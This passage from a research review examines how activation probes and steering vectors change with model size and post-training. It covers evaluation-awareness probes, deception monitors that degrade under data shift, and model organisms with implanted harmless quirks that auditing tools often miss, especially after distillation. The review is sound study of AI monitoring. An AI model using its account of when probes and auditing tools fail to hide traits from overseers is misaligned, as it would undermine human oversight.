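| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

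As model size increases, the AUROC falls steadily in Gemma but shows no steady trend in Qwen. With 200 test prompts of each kind, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, so the gap between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models could easily be chance. The drop in Gemma is too large to dismiss that way. Accuracy when asked does not consistently track either the AUROC or model size.

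Manek also tested whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark. Given the start of benchmark questions, Qwen completed them no more accurately than Gemma or Llama, and the questions were harder for all 11 models to predict than comparable text. These results remove the simplest reason for leaving Qwen out, but they don't rule out wider exposure to writing about AI evaluation.

Manek's main finding is that the best layer for probing moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones, though the evidence for the shift in Gemma comes from one model. In Llama the best layer stays near the middle, but the two sizes tested are too close together to show whether it would move. Comparing model sizes at one fixed relative depth could therefore make evaluation awareness seem to appear or vanish when only its location has changed.

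Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and so make it available in earlier layers. I think it is more likely that the probe was doing something close to counting words. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a depth of 0.02 is the first of 48 layers, and Manek read the activations before that layer's attention step. If the layers are numbered as Manek describes, no information has passed between tokens at that point, so averaging the scores over the prompt, as Manek did, only combines scores for individual tokens. Shortcuts of this kind made the public datasets unsuitable for Wu and Wei.

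Not all large Qwen models have the early peak, either. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for a last-token truth probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, including the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

### Accuracy on familiar data and robustness

These studies measured two different quantities. Wu and Wei trained and tested each probe on data built the same way, while Kumar's style tests and the evaluation-awareness work used test data that differed from the training data. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek also had only 203 prompt pairs for each probe, so their results mix the effect of model size with the effects of scarce labels and of moving to a new dataset.

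The two quantities can move in opposite directions as a model grows. Suppose, for example, that a probe can use two signals, each with noise of standard deviation 1. One reflects deception itself and separates honest from deceptive examples by 1 in every model. The other is a cue that happens to accompany deception in the training data, such as a trace of the system prompt. It separates the examples by c, which is 1 in a small model and 3 in a large one that follows instructions more closely.

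A difference-in-means probe weights each signal by how far it separates the two classes. If the main signal separates them by 1 standard deviation and a cue separates them by c, with independent noise, the probe separates them by d = √(1 + c²) on data like its training data. For normal distributions, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. When the cue stops carrying information, the probe still gives it weight, which adds only noise, and d falls to 1/√(1 + c²).

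| | Small model (c = 1) | Large model (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar test data | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Test data in which the cue is uninformative | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Probe that ignores the cue | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The large model's probe does much better on familiar data but worse after the shift, although the deception signal is equally strong in both models. Training on varied data moves a probe towards the bottom row, and Kumar's extra styles may have had this effect. Moving to a layer where the cue is weaker would have a similar effect.

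Wu and Wei's laws can therefore hold even if a probe on a larger model fails more often in use. A developer can use the laws to estimate how many labels a monitor needs and whether a probe on a model of a given size can reach a target error. No comparable curve exists yet for robustness. A good way to look for one would be to test the same probes on Wu and Wei's 20 models, using text that differs in style or source from the probes' training data.

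## How steerability changes with model size

Probe error falls fairly smoothly as models grow. If steerability changed as smoothly, a developer could test a vector on a small model and estimate how well the same method would work on a large one. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared steering across model sizes, and their results range from a steep decline in steerability with size to a clear improvement.

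### Weaker refusal steering in larger Llama 2 models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each test question paired a dangerous request with two answers, one refusing and one complying. They added a difference-in-means vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and measured how much the model's choice of the refusing answer changed. The peak effect shrank as the models grew, and they fitted it with an exponential:

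y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. A curve with three constants can fit three declining points almost regardless of what produced them. This one also fails outside its range, predicting about 1.7 at 1 billion parameters, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

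Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the layer where it is added. They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. They argue that post-training had already pushed these models close to the refusing end, which left more room to steer away from it.

### Predicting what will steer from the model's own vocabulary

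Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the opposite trend in Pythia, using a predictor that is also relevant to whether steering results transfer between models. The predictor, A_lin, is based on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model multiplies its final activation by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token. The logit lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. A_lin is the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the correct answer first at a given layer, and it requires no training.

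A toy model shows why this might predict steering. Each activation is a pair of numbers. The score for "France" is the first number, the score for "Spain" is its negative, and the score for "the" is the second number. At an early layer, a prompt about Paris gives (1, 3) and one about Madrid gives (−1, 3), so the lens outputs "the" for both. The steering vector from Madrid to Paris is (2, 0), and adding it to the Madrid activation gives (1, 3), which still outputs "the". At a later layer, the activations are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), so the lens outputs the right country for both prompts. Adding the steering vector, now (8, 0), to the Madrid activation changes the output from "Spain" to "France". A probe that reads the first number separates the two prompts perfectly at both layers.

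The same reasoning holds for a real model if its readout is roughly linear. The effect of adding a vector d then depends on how much d raises the target token's logit when passed through the unembedding. This ignores how later layers process the change, so the argument best suits late layers and concepts that correspond to a single word.

#### Which concepts and which layers

Billa first compared five sets of prompts, on subjects such as arithmetic and geography, and found no significant correlation between a set's A_lin and how well steering worked on it (0.18). Because these sets differed in format and number of possible answers, Billa then built 25 sets with balanced groups, consistent templates and two answers each, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and even or odd. For each set, Billa added the difference in means at each layer and recorded the largest rise in the target word's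 probability.

In five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the rank correlation between a set's peak A_lin and the largest rise in the target's probability under steering was 0.86 to 0.91, measured on 23 or 24 of these sets. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the continent set had a peak A_lin of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.198. The set for dangerous or safe things had a peak of 0 and a rise of 0.001.

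A_lin also predicts steering effects across model families. When measured in Gemma-2-2B, it predicted the effects in Qwen2.5-7B with a correlation of 0.85 and in Llama-3.1-8B with 0.88, almost as well as each model's own A_lin did. Developers could therefore screen concepts on a small model before steering a larger one. Tan and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of behaviours by steerability score was mostly the same in two models. The A_lin result covers more models, but much simpler concepts.

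Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because concepts with an A_lin near zero hardly steer. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation within a model was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Billa attributes the gap to model size, but the highest value came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five, so the model family may matter more. The prediction also failed outright for some concepts. In Gemma, the even-or-odd set had a peak A_lin of 0.27, yet steering barely moved the answer because the vector ranked the target word below 13,000 others.

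Billa tested whether A_lin could be used to choose a layer on the five original sets in Gemma-2-2B. A_lin was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, its correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on the five sets. Because both quantities grow with depth, Billa also controlled for layer number, which lowered the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. On four sets, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin matched or nearly matched steering at the best layer found by exhaustive search. On the geography set, A_lin was highest at the last layer, where steering had 0.1% of its best effect, but excluding that layer solved the problem. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect on any of the five sets.

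A trained linear probe was a poor guide to which layer to steer. It classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate gave a rise of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. Billa calls a concept nonlinearly encoded at a layer if a small neural network can read it there but the lens cannot. The linear probe's success suggests, more simply, that the concept is linearly readable there but not yet aligned with the output.

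#### The Pythia ladder

Billa then ran 23 of the two-answer sets on five sizes of Pythia.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts Billa counts as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between peak A_lin and the rise | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Billa summarises this as growth that levels off after 2.8 billion parameters, with the mean effect increasing about 3.4-fold. But the entire increase occurs between the smallest model and the 410-million-parameter model, which already matches the largest one. The next size up does worse.

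The number of steerable concepts does rise steadily, but it includes any concept whose peak A_lin is above 0.1, and A_lin predicts the effect of steering rather than measuring it. A_lin also depends heavily on whether the model knows the answer. In Gemma it was 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the rest. The number may therefore rise simply because larger Pythia models know more of the answers.

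### Judged text from larger models

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 to produce training examples for safety classifiers. They needed usable text, and we can't tell whether a steered model still writes well from Llama 2's choices between two answers or Pythia's next-word probabilities. They steered the models towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy, using vectors computed in four ways and ten strengths, and generated answers of 256 tokens.

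A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, a reward model rated its coherence, and a third measure captured the variety of its vocabulary. Deshpande and colleagues combined the three in a harmonic mean. This score was lower for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter model in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. The smaller model was significantly better in eight combinations and the larger one in two. The larger model's average rating for the behaviour alone was also lower, so coherence and variety do not explain the whole gap.

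Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, they steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They report that steering controlled larger models more strongly, and that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at steering strengths where smaller ones did not. The pattern was broadly consistent across the three families, but they describe it in general terms and do not fit a curve. Prompting improved even faster with size, from weaker than steering in small models to about equal in large ones.

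Their explanation is that a larger model's extra layers can absorb the intervention without disrupting the text. Ali and colleagues used nearly the same mechanism to explain why larger models respond *less*. Extra layers can explain both results only if they dampen the side effects of steering more than its intended effect.

### An audit of 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined whether a trend in steerability with model size could come from how steerability is measured. The study steered models towards concepts such as Paris, using the difference between mean activations on sentences about the concept and on neutral sentences. It first tested five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters under common default settings: a raw vector, a fixed multiplier and layer, and the probability of the concept's first token as the measure.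 The effect rose with every increase in size. The paper acknowledges that the steering literature had not claimed that steerability rises with size, so it was testing a result that the defaults could produce.

#### Raw and relative strength

The first confound is how steering strength is measured. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as an activation of length 50 in a small model, but only 5% as long as an activation of length 200 in a large one. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it rotates the activation by 11 degrees in the small model and 3 degrees in the large one. The large model will look harder to steer because the vector is a quarter as strong relative to its activations. A vector of length 40 would match the small model's 20%. If the large model is instead steered with its own difference in means, and that vector has length 60, the ratio is 30% and the large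 model will look easier to steer.

Across the Qwen3 models, the vector's length was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clean relation to size. Wu and colleagues therefore scaled every vector to length 1, written d̂, and set its strength as a fraction c of the typical activation length ‖h‖ at that layer:

h′ = h + c·‖h‖·d̂

They note that this makes doses more comparable but does not guarantee the same functional effect in each model.

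#### Layer, strength and specificity

The second confound is the choice of layer and strength, which they call the operating point. The effect peaked at a moderate strength, as in Bas and Novak's tests, but that strength differed between models. The effect also depended sharply on the layer. At one fixed setting, the share of concepts that passed their tests jumped between 0.25 and 0.88 across the five model sizes.

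They therefore chose the layer and strength on some concepts and measured the effect on others, using 24 concepts in all. The pass rates were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75 from the smallest model to the largest. For every model, the chosen layer was about 80% of the way through the network. This was the deepest layer they tested, so the best layer could be deeper.

The third confound is the measure, because a rise in the probability of "Paris" could come from a general disturbance. They therefore measured the log-probability of words related to Paris minus that of words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. To pass, the Paris vector had to raise this difference, the Tokyo vector had to reverse it, and random vectors had to do neither. They also compared the scores with a null distribution and calculated bootstrap confidence intervals.

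#### What remains of the trend

With these controls, steering had a significant effect at all five sizes. The estimated effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues detected no trend but caution that a moderate rise is still possible.

The uncertainty is probably larger than that interval suggests. The interval comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it does not reflect how much one training run differs from another. The average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, and the jumps between neighbouring sizes are much bigger than any trend. An ordinary regression that treats each model as one observation gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, so five models are barely enough to distinguish a steep rise from a steep fall.

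The audit also provides less evidence than Wu and colleagues claim about which confound produced the original rise. They state that correcting any one of the three removes the trend. They tested this by switching the units and the operating point separately, but all four combinations used the corrected measure. The experiment therefore shows that the new measure is enough to make the trend insignificant, but not whether changing only the units would have done the same. Correcting the units and the operating point did not shrink the slope either. It was 0.22 with raw units and a fixed setting, and 0.31, with a much wider interval, after both corrections.

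The effect was still clearly positive in larger models. The table gives the average effects in the four families with models above and below 20 billion parameters.

| Family | Up to 14 billion parameters | 24 billion and above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2, 13.1 | 4.9 (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 11.0, 13.1, 11.0 | 4.5 (70B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 | 5.5 (24B) |
| Gemma 2 | 21.0 | 22.9 (27B) |

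In three of the four families, the largest model had the smallest effect. Wu and colleagues reasonably avoid interpreting this as a decline, because they searched fewer layers and strengths in the large models. However, their search did include the layer selected for every smaller Qwen3 model. They also ran the large models at reduced numerical precision, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since Qwen3-32B gave similar effects at full and reduced precision (4.9 and 4.3). The data are therefore compatible with weaker steering above 20 billion parameters, which a full search could confirm or rule out.

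### Why the ladders disagree

The five studies differ in almost every setting that the audit identified as important.

| Study | Models | Strength | Layer | Measure | Effect as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 3 sizes | raw | best of all | choice between two answers | falls |
| Billa | Pythia base, 5 sizes | raw | best of all | probability of one word | rises once, then uneven |
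| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 2 sizes | raw | all at once | judged text | falls |
| Braun and colleagues | 3 families, 4 or 5 sizes each | raw | middle to late | scored summaries | rises |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 base, 5 sizes | relative | chosen on held-out concepts | log-probability against a control | no detectable trend |

Only the audit used relative strength in its main comparison. The choice of strength could matter most for OLMo, where the researchers applied the same range of multipliers to both sizes and added the vector at every layer. A larger model usually has more layers, so the same multiplier adds the vector more times. The 32-billion-parameter model might have done better at lower strengths than the smaller model.

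The best layer for steering seems to depend on the behaviour. It was about 40% of the way through the network for refusal in Llama 2, around 80% for concepts such as Paris, and usually in the last quarter for Billa's next-word answers. Researchers who steer every model at the same depth can wrongly conclude that a model responds poorly when they have only chosen a poor layer. The middle-to-late layers used for the summaries were chosen by rule of thumb.

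Post-training changes how likely a behaviour is before steering, which affects any measure of steering based on probability. A steering vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. If the larger Llama 2 chat models refused more firmly before steering, the same increase in log-odds would raise their probability of refusal by less. The Pythia models had no post-training, and the concepts tested on them are not behaviours a developer would reinforce or suppress. In the summarisation models, by contrast, toxicity appeared only at steering strengths that badly damaged the text, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training.

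Log-probabilities avoid the ceiling but can change a lot with no visible effect on the output. If steering makes "Paris" a hundred times more likely, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but the model will still almost never write the word. Log-probabilities can also rise while the text breaks down. In one example, Wu and colleagues added a Paris vector to Llama-3.1-8B. At a relative strength of 0.2, the model moved an everyday story to a street near the Eiffel Tower, and at 0.35 it wrote "Parisian" over and over. The strengths in their main search ran from 0.25 to 4, so some of the effects they measured may come from strengths at which the model could no longer write a sentence.

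Each study compares only a few model sizes. With two sizes, as in OLMo, any difference between the training runs can be mistaken for an effect of size. None of the five studies combines relative steering strength, a layer chosen on held-out data and judgments of the generated text across several model sizes. Until one does, a developer who moves to a larger model should retune the layer and strength before concluding from a weak result that the model is hard to steer.

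## Comparisons before and after post-training

A base model and the chat model made from it share an architecture, a tokenizer and everything the base model learned from pre-training text. If a direction controls refusal in one and not in the other, the cause lies in post-training. A difference between Llama and Qwen could also come from their architectures, tokenizers or pre-training data. Models of different sizes in the same family usually come from separate training runs, so they differ in more than size.

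A base model and its post-trained version are easier to compare because they still use roughly the same coordinates. Researchers can move a vector or probe between them without fitting a map, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.

Post-training changes several things at once, since the examples, objective, number of steps and prompt format all differ from pre-training. A chat model also comes from a single post-training run, and a second run with a different random seed would have produced a slightly different model. Researchers need to know how much two such runs would differ before they attribute a difference between the base and chat models to post-training.

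### How far apart two runs of one recipe are

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures this for three methods of training Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewards correct answers.

They took SAEs trained on the base model at layers 14 and 22 and ran 500 passages of ordinary text through each version of the model. For every feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22, they computed

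w(i, j) = average over passages of (activation of i × activation of j)

and kept the 10,000 pairs with the largest weights. They compared two models by the overlap J between their lists, which is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of pairs on either list. If x of the N pairs differ, J = (N − x)/(N + x). The table uses this formula to convert their results into the number of pairs replaced.

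| Model and training | Replaced between two runs of the recipe | Replaced between the base and a run | Runs further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 175–194 | 294–317 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 112–130 | 226–231 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO (29 steps) | 154–170 | 161–181 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 180–201 | 172–197 | 0 of 5 |

The effect of SFT clearly exceeds run-to-run noise in both models, but in Qwen the gap between two runs is more than half the size of the apparent effect. The effect of DPO is close to its noise level, with three of four runs outside the noise after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60. DPO also changed fewer pairs than SFT at the same number of steps, but its learning rate was ten times lower, so this is more a comparison of training recipes than of objectives.

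GRPO raised accuracy on the function-calling task by 36 percentage points, but its effect on the pairs stayed within the noise. Chen and colleagues are right to call this a failure to detect a change, not evidence that there was none. If each run had replaced a different set of about 185 pairs, two runs would differ by about 370. They differ by about 190, so roughly half of the replacements recur from run to run. Some may recur only because pairs near the 10,000 cut-off are easily displaced.

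They also calculated how much certainty reruns can provide. If post-training changed the model no more than rerunning the recipe does, the base model would look like one more run, and any of the k + 1 models could be the outlier. The chance that it is the base model can be as high as 1/(k + 1). Four runs can therefore never give a p-value below 0.2, however large the gap, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 runs. In a later set of 20 SFT runs, all fell outside the noise, which gives a p-value of 1/21.

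#### The Tulu 3 sequence

Tulu 3 is a public post-training pipeline whose developers released a model after each stage. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B and applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with either PPO or GRPO. Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on Tulu 3 at layers 16 and 25.

| Comparison | Pairs replaced, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Base to SFT | about 1,980 |
| SFT to DPO | about 1,140 |
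| DPO to PPO | about 210 |
| DPO to GRPO | about 490 |
| PPO to GRPO | about 510 |

SFT and DPO account for most of the change. But there is only one model per stage, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if training were repeated. We can't use the variation across the Llama reruns in the earlier table as an estimate, because those runs trained a small adapter on 900 examples, while the Tulu developers updated the whole model on far more data.

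For the reinforcement-learning stage, the only available baseline is the distance between the PPO and GRPO models, and neither model is further from their shared DPO parent than from the other. Even a clear gap would have been weak evidence, because the lowest possible p-value with two runs is 1/3, and these two differ in algorithm as well as seed. The Tulu sequence therefore cannot establish whether reinforcement learning had its own effect on the activations.

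A more basic error is to study only the post-trained model. In Qwen, the top 1% of layer-22 features received 42.7% of the total weight in the base model and 42.9% in the GRPO version. Someone who looked only at the GRPO version could mistake this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

A change in the list of pairs also does not show that the model computes its answers differently. When Chen and colleagues disrupted the layer-14 features found only on the SFT list, the output changed much more than when they disrupted random features. But the effect of these features, relative to that of features found only on the base list, was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. If the fine-tuned model used a new mechanism, the relative effect should have been larger there.

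### Truth and refusal after post-training

Post-training should disturb refusal more than truth, because only refusal depends on developers' choices. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. It compared base, SFT-only and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and added Qwen and Gemma models for refusal.

The truth direction, computed as a difference in means, was highly similar before and after post-training, and researchers could use one model's direction to intervene on the other. The refusal directions differed: the post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained model. This is probably because a base model has had little training in refusing. The difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may reflect what the requests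 are about rather than the signal that later triggers refusal.

To study factual knowledge, Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement and a matching false one, then copied a single activation from the true run into the false run to see whether the model now answered "TRUE". The layers and tokens where this worked were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copies in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new representations that the base model cannot use.

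### Whether a base-model probe still works on the chat model

For monitoring, a developer mainly needs to know whether an old probe still works on a new model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on one Llama and three Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes had to detect unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the original developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

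The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other benchmarks, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. A rotation of this size can leave AUROC almost unchanged. For example, if the two classes lie 3 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. If the separation then rotates by 35 degrees into a direction the probe ignores, 3 × cos 35° = 2.46 standard deviations remain, and the AUROC falls to 0.96. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle alone. These rotations are far smaller than the random-looking ones McCann found between separately trained copies of a model.

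The signal that survived was partly a sensitivity to alarming language. On the second set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos fed in the prompts as raw text, without the chat template that surrounds a user's message in a deployed model. The results therefore do not cover the template tokens just before the answer, from which Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions.

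Smaller updates have degraded probes more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also uses XSTest, with probes trained on the original Qwen2.5-3B and then frozen. After the model was lightly fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, the probes' AUROC fell by roughly 8 to 10 points. Running the model at lower numerical precision caused no comparable drop.

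*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that retraining a probe on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model still represented the information, but along a different direction. Training on privacy did the most harm to probes for private information, while safety training left a probe for refusal and compliance comparatively stable. The effect of safety training differs between the two studies, but in both, the loss did not depend only on the amount of training.

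Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies probe different tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship by moving them between base and post-trained models. Their performance changed little at the tokens of the text itself, but they worked only partially at the final token, where the model forms its answer. In the last third of the layers, the separation at that token was at most 2.0 standard deviations on average, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.92, and was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, which may be a safer place to read. Token position can't explain all of the disagreement, because *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* also found losses in probes that read the model's response.

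SAEs trained on base models also transfer unevenly to chat models. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B did almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model. In the same work, an SAE trained on the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

### Exchanging trained steering vectors

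In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) exchanged steering vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and maths-tuned versions of the same model. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning to help the model solve more maths problems, rather than computing them from contrasting texts. They added one vector at each layer, starting from zeros, and kept the model's own weights frozen.

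They scored each exchange by its normalised gain:

gain = (score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and 0 means they have no effect. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 12.0% on six maths benchmarks without vectors, 36.4% with its own and 30.0% with vectors borrowed from the maths version, so its gain was (30.0 − 12.0)/(36.4 − 12.0) = 0.74.

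| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1 | 0.28 | none available |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | 1 | none available |

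Half of the 14 exchanges gave gains between 0.3 and 0.6. In all three groups, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruction-tuned model than the instruction-tuned model's vectors did in the base model. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions behind better maths performance largely survive fine-tuning and instruction tuning.

The raw scores weaken that conclusion because some gains have small denominators. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's own vectors raised its score only from 35.8% to 38.9%, so its gain of −0.34 is a loss of about one percentage point.

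The prompt format matters more, because changing the chat template eliminated the transfer of the base model's vectors even though neither model's weights changed. The gain of 0.74 for Llama comes from a test in which both versions used the same template. With that template, the instruction-tuned model scored 3.3% without vectors and 17.0% with the base model's vectors. With a different template, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the base model's vectors and 26.1% with its own.

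The vectors may partly encode how to begin an answer. In a separate experiment on the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. The exchanged vectors acted at every layer, so they may do more. But if versions of one model share a habit of opening solutions in a certain way, that alone would produce some transfer between them, and the transfer would depend on the template.

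### The same trait installed in different ways

Researchers can also use this design to keep the behaviour the same and change how training produces it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

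They installed each quirk in seven ways. Three methods trained a finished model further, on sample conversations, on synthetic documents that describe the quirk, or on preference pairs. Each was run with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, used OLMo, whose training data is public. The researchers altered part of the original preference data and reran that stage of post-training, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else taught at that stage.

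A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until the organisms with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all had a rate within 6 percentage points of the version made by the realistic method. The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary outputs. It rarely could, but it often guessed the quirk of a group of submarine models, so they dropped that group from the main results.

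#### How well the tools found the quirks

They then used four interpretability tools to look for the quirks. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For the second, they steered the organism with the average difference between its activations and those of the model it came from, and a language model guessed the quirk from the steered text. The other two were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how activations change between layers.

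Results varied widely between organisms that behaved alike. For every quirk, organisms trained with the realistic method had the lowest or second-lowest scores with both activation oracles and steering, and they averaged 10.8% with the oracles. The ranking of training methods otherwise changed with the quirk and the tool.

Scores were lowest after distillation, in which a clean model of the other architecture learned the quirk from an organism's outputs. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but 16.3% of the time in these students. The rate was 5.6% for students of organisms made with preference training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes a quirk easy to find, and that students don't pick up this style because they learn only from ordinary-looking answers.

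Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with OLMo, it lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount of unrelated data makes quirks harder to detect. Submarine organisms trained on synthetic quirk data were harder to interpret than those trained on existing data.

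Training on the cake data in three different orders gave similar scores, which varied far less than scores between training methods. This check covers only one quirk, and the tools were generally poor at finding it, so scores had little room to vary. It also changed only the order of the data, while the reruns by Chen and colleagues changed the starting values of the trained adapter as well.

Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of the methods. Rankings for Italian food with the oracles and steering were similar on OLMo and Gemma, but rankings for the cake facts were quite different. The oracles' scores for Italian food differed greatly between training methods when the oracles could compare an organism with the original model, but were about the same for every method when they could not.

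#### What a single organism can validate

A tool that finds a trait in one model organism may be responding to traces of how the researchers installed it. An unwanted trait in a new model is more likely to have emerged during broad post-training, and the developer usually has no copy without the trait to compare against. A good score on a narrowly fine-tuned organism is therefore likely to overstate how well the tool will do on a new model. A tool that scores poorly on one organism may still work on the same trait installed another way.

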